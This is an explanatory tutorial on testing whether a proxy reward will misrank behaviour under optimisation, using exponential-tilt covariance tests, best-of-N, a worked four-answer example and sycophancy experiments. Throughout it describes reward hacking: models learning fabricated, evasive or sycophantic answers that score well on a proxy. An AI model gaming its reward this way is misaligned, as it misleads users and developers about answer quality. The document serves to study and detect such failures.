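# How to test whether a proxy reward misranks behaviour near a reference policy

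## The problem: a score that agrees with the goal only on familiar behaviour

A proxy reward is a score that developers use to train an AI system in place of the quality they actually want. Chatbot developers, for example, want accurate, useful and harmless answers, but no formula measures that quality. They instead train the chatbot to raise a score that tracks it fairly well, usually the output of a second model trained on people's judgements. The quality itself, here called the true reward and written J, can be observed only through human ratings or a stronger, more expensive judge. Heavy optimisation tends to make the proxy diverge from the true reward, because the chatbot learns behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys its forms in language models, such as padded answers,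 flattery and invented reasoning. It describes a common pattern in which high scores go with real quality early in training, but stop doing so once optimisation reaches kinds of output that were scarce in the scoring model's training data.

Developers want to know before training whether a score will stop agreeing with the goal on unfamiliar behaviour. Several statistics can help detect this, computed mostly from answers the model already gives. What these statistics measure depends on how training turns a score into behaviour.

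### From a score to a policy

A policy assigns a probability to each action. For a chatbot given a fixed prompt, π(y) is the probability that it gives answer y. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before optimisation, and its answers count as normal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each answer, and the proxy reward for answer y is r(y).

Most proxy rewards for chatbots are models that developers fit to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). An answer that scores one point higher is therefore preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher is preferred 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change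 them.

Training on this score alone would let the policy drift anywhere, so developers charge it for leaving the reference policy. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. Training then aims to maximise

E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π[r] is the average proxy reward under π. A larger β means a weaker charge and so more optimisation. The literature is inconsistent here: Wang and colleagues, like many others, write β for the weight of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the β used here.

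Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the best policy for this objective in closed form:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β r) under the reference policy and makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential tilt. Each extra point of proxy reward multiplies an answer's odds by e to the power β.

The proof takes two lines. Insert the formula for πᵦ into the definition of KL(π‖πᵦ) and the logarithm splits into three terms: KL(π‖π₀) − β E_π[r] + log Z. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

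E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀) = (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π‖πᵦ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a negated divergence, so it is at most zero and equals zero only when π = πᵦ. The tilt is therefore the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same identity to show that any other policy falls short of the best attainable value by exactly KL(π‖πᵦ)/β.

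Real training only approximates this tilt, because it adjusts network weights that affect many prompts at once, and it may stop early. Shapira and colleagues note that the standard algorithms target the tilt when they run near convergence on a sufficiently flexible network. A developer can still study the formula without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this by drawing 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(β r). This method cannot give weight to an answer that was not drawn.

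Best-of-N is a cruder way to use the score and needs no training. It draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-N returns y with probability F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ, a formula that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) takes from earlier work. For continuous scores, the same paper shows that best-of-N multiplies the reference density of y by N · F(y)ᴺ⁻¹, which is an exponential tilt of strength N − 1 applied to log F(y) instead of r(y). Best-of-N therefore depends only on the order of the scores. Raising the top answer's score from 5 to 500 doesn't change best-of-N, but it makes an exponential tilt of r(y) favour that answer far more strongly.

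### Four answers to one prompt

An invented example shows how a proxy can look sound but be badly wrong. One prompt has four possible answers. The last column is a behaviour indicator, g, which is 1 if the answer shows an undesired behaviour (here, failing to give an honest answer) and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward J | Proxy reward r | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief correct | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
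| Full correct | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Evasive | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fabricated | 0.01 | −2 | 5 | 1 |

The proxy is exactly right about three answers and wrong about the fabricated one, which the policy produces 1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the proxy's scores imply that people would choose the fabricated answer over the full correct one 95% of the time. A reward model could easily learn such an error, because only about 2% of random pairs from this policy contain the fabricated answer, so few comparisons would correct it.

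Under the reference policy, the true and proxy rewards have a correlation of about 0.60. The true reward averages 1.08 and the proxy reward 1.15. The product of the two rewards averages 0.50·1 + 0.30·4 + 0.19·0 + 0.01·(−10) = 1.60, so their covariance is 1.60 − 1.08 × 1.15 = 0.358. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.757 and 0.792, gives the correlation.

Without the fabricated answer, the two columns are identical and the correlation is exactly 1. An auditor who draws 50 answers from the reference policy has a 60% chance of never seeing the fabrication, and would then report that the proxy is perfect.

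### Answers, policies and behaviours

"Is the proxy wrong?" can mean several things, and discussions of reward hacking often run them together.

A test can check whether the proxy misranks single answers. In the example, the proxy reverses three of the six possible pairs, the ones that include the fabrication. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking at this level, as the existence of a single action whose proxy reward is far above its true reward. Such an error may be harmless if the policy never produces the action.

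A test can also check whether the proxy misranks whole policies, so that one policy has the higher average proxy reward and another the higher average true reward. This can happen even when the proxy ranks every individual answer correctly. Suppose we change the proxy so that the full correct answer scores 5 and every other answer scores its true value. The proxy now ranks the four answers correctly. But a policy that gives the full answer 40% of the time and evades otherwise averages 2 on the proxy and 0.8 on the true reward, while a policy that always answers briefly averages 1 on both. The proxy exaggerates how much better the full answer is, so it ranks the riskier policy higher.

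One can also ask whether optimising the proxy makes a particular behaviour more common. Shapira and colleagues ask this about sycophancy, which they measure as the rate at which a model endorses a user's false belief. This is the easiest of these questions to test empirically, because it requires labels for g but no measure of J. The answer can be yes even when average true reward rises. For example, if the brief correct answer loses ten percentage points of probability, with eight going to the full answer and two to the evasive one, average true reward rises by 0.06 but the undesired behaviour becomes two points more common. In the original example, the proxy pushes the probabilities of the two undesired answers in opposite directions, so whether their combined probability rises depends on β.

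### Why agreement everywhere is too much to ask

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict formal definition of misranking. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie under one function does not count as a reversal, so a proxy can be unhackable even if it ties policies that the goal ranks differently.

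Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, for an owner who values the rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because any combination it ranks higher includes more of those two rooms, so the lower-ranked one can at most tie in the owner's view by including the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

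The robot has eight policies. For any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original theorem, roughly that the policies must not all lie along a single line. A chatbot's probabilities can shift by any amount, so its policies don't form a finite set. Skalse and colleagues show that if a set contains some policy and all slight variations of it, two rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must rank every policy in the set identically, unless one of them is constant and so ranks all the policies equally.

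For a single prompt, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its answer probabilities, so it changes at a constant rate as probability moves from one answer to another. Unless the proxy reward r equals aJ + b, where J is the true reward and a is positive, some shift of probability raises one average and lowers the other. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from the brief correct answer to the fabricated one raises the average proxy reward by 0.04 and lowers the average true reward by 0.03. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding result for tasks with many steps, that a single direction of change that raises one reward and lowers the other is enough to produce a misranked pair.

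Someone who needs a proxy cannot expect it to be a rescaled copy of the true reward. Considering only policies near the reference policy does not solve this, because the theorem applies to a small neighbourhood just as it does to the whole space, and the one-point shift above is already a misranking within that neighbourhood. Training does not visit every nearby policy, so the question has to narrow further, to the direction in which optimisation moves. In the idealised case, training follows the tilt, which makes the fabrication and the full answer more likely and the evasive answer less likely. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It treats an undiscovered behaviour with low proxy and high true reward as seriously as one with high proxy and low true reward, although only the latter is likely to emerge from training. They also stress that a hackable proxy need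 not lead to hacking.

### Judging a proxy from where the policy starts

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. This excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the negative of the true reward. Optimising that would make things worse, but nobody would call it a hacked proxy. The reference policy also sets a threshold for how bad a result must be to count as hacking, since a mediocre result is not enough.

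A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situation-action pairs that the reference policy produces. For a chatbot, each pair is a prompt and its answer. The proxy may be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never shows. A correlated proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower average true reward than the reference policy. The four-answer proxy is both correlated and hackable. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.60, and the policy that maximises it always fabricates, which gives a true reward of −2, compared with 1.08 for the reference policy. Hackability describes the result of unlimited optimisation, so training on a hackable proxy may still raise the true reward if it stops early.

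Researchers disagree about the threshold. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if optimising it falls short of the best achievable true reward. They work on cases where no good reference policy exists, so beating the reference proves little. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that distance from the optimum cannot separate beneficial results from harmful ones, and set the threshold at the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. If silence is worth 0 in the example, a policy trained on the proxy to an average true reward of 0.5 counts as hacked for Laidlaw and colleagues and as beneficial for Marklund and colleagues. The reference policy is the more useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to optimise a model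 already in use, because the alternative is to keep that policy.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulates cars merging from an on-ramp onto a highway. Most cars follow a model of human driving, and a learned policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous ones. The goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp did not move.

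Laidlaw and colleagues used this simulator with a reference policy that imitates human driving. Under that policy, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy. Optimising speed without any penalty again blocked the ramp, and the true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands).

Pan and colleagues had also measured the correlation, over 30 simulated runs at a time, and found it negative in this case. Their runs came from policies in training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues sampled individual moments of human-like driving. Measuring runs instead of moments may explain part of the reversal, but so may the difference in drivers. People hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so a sample of their driving contains almost none of the behaviour on which speed and commute time disagree.

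## The covariance test: which way the policy moves first

The exponential tilt only reweights the reference policy's existing answers, so averages over that policy determine how the tilt changes any quantity. Shapira and colleagues use this to write the change in any feature of the answers as a covariance. A developer can use the sign of a simpler version of that covariance to predict, before training, which way the feature will move first.

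### The exact change

Let g be any bounded number attached to an answer. It may be the behaviour indicator, but the true reward J works just as well. Write E₀ and Cov₀ for averages and covariances under the reference policy, and E_β for averages under the tilted policy. Weighting each answer by the tilt's factor, exp(β r) / Z, gives the tilted average of g:

E_β[g] = E₀[g · exp(β r)] / Z.

Now subtract the reference average, E₀[g], written as E₀[g] · Z / Z so that both terms share a denominator. Since Z = E₀[exp(β r)], the numerator becomes

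E₀[g · exp(β r)] − E₀[g] · E₀[exp(β r)],

which is the definition of a covariance. Therefore

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(β r)) / Z.

This holds exactly at every β, not only small ones. Z is always positive, so g rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the covariance and Z by the same factor, so the result doesn't change.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the same identity for the gain in one reward when training optimises another. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, prove it independently for generators that developers steer with easily computed substitutes for a score that is hard to compute. They also show that a proxy passes the test if it is the average true reward given some set of easily computed signals, unless those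 signals don't help predict the true reward. The covariance of such a proxy with the true reward equals the proxy's own variance, which can't be negative.

A developer can use the identity by replacing each average with a mean over sampled answers. In the summarisation and safety tasks that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried, the estimated gain in the optimised reward usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, though more slowly at large β, where a few high-scoring answers carry most of the weight. A stable estimate can still be badly wrong. In the four-answer example, a sample with no fabrications gives an estimated average true reward of about 1.54 at β = 1, but the correct value is 0.54.

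### The weak-optimisation form

When β is small, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r. A constant has no covariance with anything, so the 1 drops out, and Z is close to 1. What remains is

E_β[g] − E₀[g] ≈ β · Cov₀(g, r),

with an error of order β². The covariance test reads off the sign of Cov₀(g, r), or of Cov₀(J, r) when the question is about true reward. In the example Cov₀(J, r) is 0.358, so the true reward should rise at first. At β = 0.1 the formula predicts a gain of 0.036 and the exact gain is 0.033.

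The same kind of formula gives the slope at any later point. Differentiating E₀[g · exp(β r)] / Z with the quotient rule, Shapira and colleagues obtain

dE_β[g]/dβ = E_β[g · r] − E_β[g] · E_β[r] = Cov_β(g, r).

The slope at any β is again a covariance between g and r, but under the tilted policy. At β = 0 the two policies coincide, so the covariance test measures the slope at the starting point. As β grows, the policy and the covariance both change, and the covariance can cross zero.

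Setting g = r makes the slope equal to the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative. The average proxy reward therefore never falls as β grows, as *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) points out, so a rising proxy score during training is no evidence that the true reward is rising too. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives the slope formula for a tilt that reweights prompts instead of answers. It shows that on any range of β where the tilted covariance with true value is zero or negative, the proxy keeps improving while the true value stalls or declines. The gap between the average proxy reward and the average true value grows wherever r − J covaries positively with r. In the four-answer example, r − J is 7 for the fabrication and 0 for the other answers, and its covariance with r is about 0.27. The gap grows from 0.07 under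 the reference policy to 1.98 at β = 1.

With many prompts, the test averages the covariances within each prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove that if this average is positive, the behaviour is more common than at the start for every positive β up to some β₀ > 0. The theorem gives no value for β₀. A single covariance over the pooled answers to all prompts can have a different sign. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to an easy question highly and ranks the answers to each question at random. The model being trained also does better on easy questions, so the pooled covariance between score and quality is positive. But optimisation doesn't improve quality, because the policy can't change which question it is asked.

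### Behaviours that an answer either shows or doesn't

For a yes/no behaviour, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two groups of answers. Let p be the share of reference answers with g = 1. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β r) among those answers and m₀ the average among the rest. Then E₀[g · exp(β r)] = p · m₁, and Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀, so the share of the behaviour after the tilt is

p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀).

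Subtracting p gives the change,

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The difference m₁ − m₀ is the exponential reward gap. If it is positive, the behaviour becomes more common at that β. For small β, by the same approximation as before, the behaviour's frequency changes by about β · p(1 − p) times the mean reward gap, which is the average proxy reward of answers that show the behaviour minus that of answers that don't. A developer who only wants to know whether the behaviour first becomes more or less common can score both groups of answers and compare their averages.

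The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes/no variable. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers show the behaviour and is zero when all or none do. The tilt changes p by shifting probability between answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't, so it can't change p if either group has zero probability. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that sticks to what it knows, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophancy for training to amplify.

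That conclusion holds only if the scores are not too extreme. Rearranging the formula for the new share shows that the tilt multiplies the odds of the behaviour, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀, however small p is. A rare behaviour's share therefore barely moves at first, but the behaviour can end up dominating if its score is high enough. In the example, fabrication alone has a share of 0.01, so p(1 − p) is 0.0099, and its mean reward gap is about 3.9. The weak-optimisation form predicts a rise of less than four percentage points at β = 1. But m₁/m₀ is 39, so the share of fabricated answers rises from 1% to 28%.

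### The path of the four-answer example

In the original example, g = 1 for both evasive and fabricated answers, which together make up 20% of the reference policy's output. Their average proxy reward is (0.19 · 0 + 0.01 · 5) / 0.20 = 0.25, while the two correct answers average 1.375. The difference is −1.125, and multiplying it by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives a covariance of −0.18. Both versions of the test are reassuring, since the true reward should rise and the undesired behaviour should become rarer.

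| β | Average true reward | Average proxy reward | Share with g = 1 | Exponential reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1.155 | 1.41 | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.57 | 0.16 | −0.49 |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 1.86 | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.52 | 0.32 | 3.90 |

Both predictions are correct at first and wrong later. The true reward peaks near β = 0.35, returns to its starting value near β = 0.61, and has halved by β = 1. The undesired share bottoms out at just under 16% near β = 0.41 and passes 20% again near β = 0.74, where the exponential reward gap changes sign. The policy improves at first because full correct answers replace evasive ones. But the weight on the fabricated answer grows as exp(5β), while the weight on the full answer grows only as exp(2β). At β = 1 these factors are 148 and 7.4, a large enough difference to offset the fabrication's tiny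 starting share.

The mean reward gap weights every answer in a group by its reference probability. The exponential gap gives more weight to higher scores as β grows, and at very large β its sign depends only on which group contains the highest-scoring answer. Shapira and colleagues give a case in which the direction reverses as β increases. Every answer with the bad behaviour scores 1, while a good answer occasionally scores very high and otherwise scores 0. If one good answer in ten scores 5, the good answers average 0.5, so the mean gap favours the bad behaviour and weak optimisation amplifies it. Beyond about β = 0.30, the rare high scores outweigh the bad behaviour's constant score of 1, and the bad behaviour becomes rarer than in the reference policy.

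The direction lasts if the scores in one group are at least as high as those in the other at every quantile, because the exponential gap then has the same sign at every β. Comparing averages cannot establish this. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) add a second-order term to estimate the curvature of the early gain. They treat a positive first-order term as support for optimisation only within a range the developer has checked.

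Comparing the result with the reference policy doesn't show how much more true reward the developer would have gained by optimising it directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write this shortfall as a covariance too, one that contains the exponential of β times the proxy's error. In the example, the shortfall is 0.11 at β = 0.35, 0.20 at β = 0.5 and 1.00 at β = 1. So there is already a shortfall at the peak, where the true reward is still above its starting value. They conclude that the damage from an imperfect proxy grows as the KL penalty weakens. This is usually true, but if the proxy and the true reward have the same single best answer, the policies optimised for each converge on it and the shortfall disappears at large β.

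Trained policies may not follow this path closely. In the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained far less proxy reward than the tilt would at the same KL divergence.

### When the two tests disagree

The test on J and the test on g can give opposite results, because g records only which group an answer belongs to. Split by group, Cov₀(J, r) has three parts. The first comes from the difference between the groups, and equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average true reward times the gap in average proxy reward, or 0.16 × (−1.475) × (−1.125) = 0.2655. The second is the covariance among the correct answers, weighted by their 80% share, which is 0.1875. The third is the covariance among the undesired answers, weighted by their 20% share, which is −0.095 because the proxy scores fabrication above evasion and the true reward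 does the opposite. The total is 0.358. The test on g depends only on the proxy gap in the first part, so it cannot detect an error inside either group.

Raising the fabrication's score from 5 to 20 makes Cov₀(J, r) −0.10 and Cov₀(g, r) −0.06. The undesired behaviour still becomes rarer at first, but the true reward falls from the start, because the harm from a few evasions turning into fabrications outweighs the benefit of the other changes.

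The opposite disagreement arises when the proxy overrates both the best answers and the evasive ones. Suppose it scores the brief, full, evasive and fabricated answers 1, 3, 2 and 5. Then Cov₀(J, r) is 0.22 and Cov₀(g, r) is 0.064, so the true reward and the undesired behaviour both rise. A developer who cares mostly about average quality would accept this proxy, but one who had promised not to increase evasion would reject it.

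The frequency of undesired behaviour and the true reward can also give conflicting results later on the path, even when they agree at the start. Between about β = 0.61 and β = 0.74 in the original example, the undesired behaviour is rarer than under the reference policy, but the true reward is lower. At β = 0.7 the undesired share is 19%, and nearly two thirds of that is fabrication, whereas at the start almost all of it was evasion. Someone monitoring only g would see an improvement in this range.

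### A penalty as a measure of size

The sign of the exponential gap says nothing about how strongly the proxy favours a behaviour. Shapira and colleagues supply a measure of that by asking how much they would have to subtract from the score of every answer that shows the behaviour to stop it becoming more common. Subtracting λ multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ) and leaves m₀ alone. The two are equal, and the share stays at p, when

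λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. They prove that, of all the policies that don't increase the behaviour, the tilt with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the tilt without it. They also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts, since a separate one for each would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. They did not train a model with the penalty, so the result is theoretical so far. It also depends on a reliable detector for the behaviour, which the model could learn to fool during training.

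A developer who never applies the penalty can still use λ to measure, in the proxy's own units, how much the proxy favours the undesired answers as a group. In the example at β = 1, m₁ is 8.37 and m₀ is 4.47, so λ is about 0.63. The Bradley–Terry model would give about the same advantage to an answer that people prefer 65% of the time. If λ is allowed to be negative, the formula gives −0.55 at β = 0.5 and 1.89 at β = 2. It tends to the mean reward gap, −1.125, as β approaches zero, and to the difference between the best scores in the two groups, 3, as β becomes very large. Any report of λ therefore has to state β.

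Keeping the share of undesired answers constant does not protect the true reward. With the penalty at β = 1, exactly 20% of answers are undesired, as at the start, but almost 18% of all answers are now fabricated and only about 2% are evasive. The average true reward is 0.94, higher than the 0.54 without the penalty but still below 1.08.

### Best-of-N

The same argument works for best-of-N, with ranks in place of scores. Let U(y) be the reward quantile of answer y, which is the F(y) of the earlier best-of-N formula. A particular draw is y and beats the other N − 1 draws with probability π₀(y) · U(y)ᴺ⁻¹, and any of the N draws could be the winner. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the change in the average of g is

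N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

For N = 2 this is twice the covariance between g and the quantile. The natural first test for best-of-N therefore uses the rank of each score, and its sign can differ from that of the tilt test. When the fabrication scores 20, the tilt lowers the true reward immediately, but best-of-2 raises it by 0.33, the same as when the fabrication scores 5. Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to check their theory on sycophancy, where the sign of the mean reward gap did predict the direction of drift.

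The proof assumes that no two draws tie for first place. That is reasonable for long texts, which almost never repeat, but six draws from four possible answers must include repeats. In the example at N = 6, the probabilities implied by the formula add up to 2.24 instead of 1. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the earlier formula, F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ, is exact for a finite set of answers with distinct scores. Dividing it by π₀(y) gives each answer's correct weight, and the covariance of g with that weight is the exact change.

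In order of proxy score, the cumulative probabilities of the four answers are 0.19, 0.69, 0.99 and 1. The average true reward under best-of-N works out as

4 · 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ − 0.19ᴺ − 2.

It starts at 1.08 for N = 1, peaks at about 1.66 at N = 6, returns to 1.08 at N = 26, and falls to 0.90 at N = 32 and 0.10 at N = 64. The peak is far higher than the tilt's 1.155 because best-of-N can't multiply any answer's probability by more than N, whatever its score. At N = 6, best-of-N makes the fabrication 5.9 times as likely and the full correct answer 2.8 times as likely. A tilt of β = 0.48 also makes the fabrication about 5.9 times as likely, but the full answer only 1.4 times as likely. Best-of-N ignores the size of scores, which helps here because the largest score is the mistaken one.

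The undesired share is lowest at N = 3, at 3.7%, and exceeds 20% from N = 23 onwards. It crosses its starting value before the true reward does. At N = 24, 21% of the answers are undesired, but the true reward is 1.14, still above the reference policy's, because nearly all the good answers are full ones, which raises the average enough to offset the extra fabrications.

### Imitating successful answers

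Developers sometimes use a proxy as a filter, keeping the answers that meet some criterion of success and training the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this method. If answer y succeeds with probability s(y), then by Bayes' rule the imitating policy gives it probability π₀(y) · s(y) / E₀[s]. The same subtraction as before shows that the average true reward changes by

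Cov₀(J, s) / E₀[s].

This update has no exponential, so the plain covariance gives the sign of the whole update, not just of its first movement. Russo states that the true gain from imitating success on the proxy, divided by the true gain from imitating success on the true objective, equals the correlation between the two criteria multiplied by a factor for how sharply each separates the possible actions. For tasks with many steps, the correlation is between advantages, meaning how much better each action does than the policy's average in that situation. A proxy that separates actions more sharply than the true objective can therefore produce a larger true gain, provided the two are well correlated.

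Russo's example has 100 slot-machine arms with payoffs between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine average 0.5 and usually pay close to 0 or 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Suppose a payoff counts as a success only if it exceeds a threshold. At moderately high thresholds, this improves on the faithful criterion, because the reliable arm usually exceeds the threshold and the others mostly don't. At very high thresholds, the volatile arms succeed more often, the correlation turns negative, and the update lowers the average payoff.

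In the four-answer example, let the probability of success be a fifth of the proxy score. One round of imitation then raises the true reward by 0.358 / 1.15 = 0.31, to 1.39. It removes the evasive answers, since they never succeed, and raises the share of fabrications from 1% to 4.3%. A second round with the same filter lowers the true reward to 1.23, and a third to 0.67. Repeating the covariance test on the new policy after the first round would reveal the coming decline, because the covariance between J and r is by then −0.27. The decline is also easier to predict by then, since 50 draws from the new policy include at least one fabrication 89% of the time, compared with 40% for the original policy.

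## Measuring the reward gap in samples and in preference data

The covariance test compares the average proxy reward of answers that show an undesired behaviour with that of answers that don't. A chatbot can give too many different answers for a developer to compute these averages exactly, so the developer has to estimate them from a sample. A reward model learns its scores from people's choices between answers, so a developer can also look for the same gap earlier, in those choices.

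### Estimating the gap

For each prompt, the developer draws n answers from the reference policy, marks g for each one by hand or with a second model, and scores each with the reward model. The developer then centres each score by subtracting the average score for its prompt. The estimated gap is the average centred score of the answers with g = 1 minus that of the answers with g = 0.

As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons identify only the differences between scores, so a reward model can score every answer to one prompt 10 points higher without fitting the data any worse. Centring removes these offsets, so the pooled average of g times the centred score estimates the average covariance within prompts, which the test requires.

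Averaging the gaps across prompts can give the wrong sign, because each prompt's covariance is its gap multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that show the behaviour. Suppose half the answers to one prompt show the behaviour and the gap is 0.2, while 2% of the answers to another show it and the gap is −1. The average gap is −0.4, but the average covariance is 0.015, so weak optimisation makes the behaviour more common overall.

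If a sample contains n₁ answers with g = 1 and n₀ with g = 0, and the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups are s₁ and s₀, the standard error of the gap is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀).

If rewards have the same standard deviation s among answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't, the standard error of the reward gap is s/√(n · p(1 − p)), where n is the total number of answers and p is the fraction that show the behaviour. With 128 answers, the standard error is 0.18s if half of them show the behaviour and 0.89s if 1% do. At a rate of 1%, it would take about 3,200 answers to match the precision of 128 evenly split answers.

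In the four-answer example the true gap is −1.125. A sample of 128 contains about 26 undesired answers and 102 correct ones, which gives a standard error of 0.22, so the gap is five standard errors below zero. But 28% of such samples contain no fabrications (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). In those samples every undesired answer is an evasion that scores 0, and the proxy again looks perfect when compared with the true reward. The estimated gap is about −1.375 with a standard error of 0.05, so the true gap is five reported standard errors away from the estimate.

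The reported standard error shrinks because it depends on the spread of scores in the sample, and the answer responsible for most of the spread is missing. Bootstrapping has the same defect because it recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the same 128 answers. A developer can still put an upper limit on how often the missed behaviour occurs. If 128 draws contain no fabrications, the fabrication rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

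The effect of missing the fabrication depends on β. At small β the gap is negative whether or not the sample includes a fabrication, so the test still predicts the first movement correctly. At β = 1 the exponential reward gap is 3.90, but a sample with no fabrications would give an estimate of about −3.5.

Even thousands of sampled answers can miss a behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each prompt, and used an idealised scorer that always prefers the truth to pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, about a quarter of the picked answers still agreed with the user, so in those cases none of the 4,096 answers had corrected the error.

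### Gaps on prompts that contain a user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap for sycophancy on factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. They used two of the benchmark's ways of inserting a user's belief. In the first, the user adds a hesitant opinion to the question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In the second, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The appendix lists 5,451 prompts of the first kind and 2,888 of the second. Most come from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong.

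For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with three public reward models. The models had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar across question sets and reward models. The researchers note that deployed systems often use much larger, private reward models, so the share may differ there.

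Some of the listed prompts contain no false belief. In one variant, with 1,817 prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, so it is right to agree and a positive gap is desirable. A sample prompt in the appendix asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is nothing to correct. A count of sycophantic gaps should exclude both kinds of prompt.

If a reward model gave agreeing and correcting answers the same average reward on every prompt, sampling noise alone would make the estimated gap positive on about half of them. A figure of 30–40% therefore means that these reward models scored correction higher on most prompts. Noise also makes some slightly negative gaps appear positive. With 64 answers in each group, the estimate for a true gap of −0.2 standard deviations is positive about 13% of the time.

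A second experiment makes it unlikely that noise explains all the positive gaps. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the measured gap. They then drew new answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on example answers but not on a reward, and applied best-of-N with the same reward model. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the positive-gap prompts and less often on the negative-gap ones. If the signs had been noise, agreement would have changed in the same way in both groups.

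Best-of-N selects answers using the same scores that define the gap, so some agreement between the two is built in. The experiment tested whether a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers, and whether an average predicts which answer scores highest, and found that both were true. The experiment does not show whether training would move a model in the same direction.

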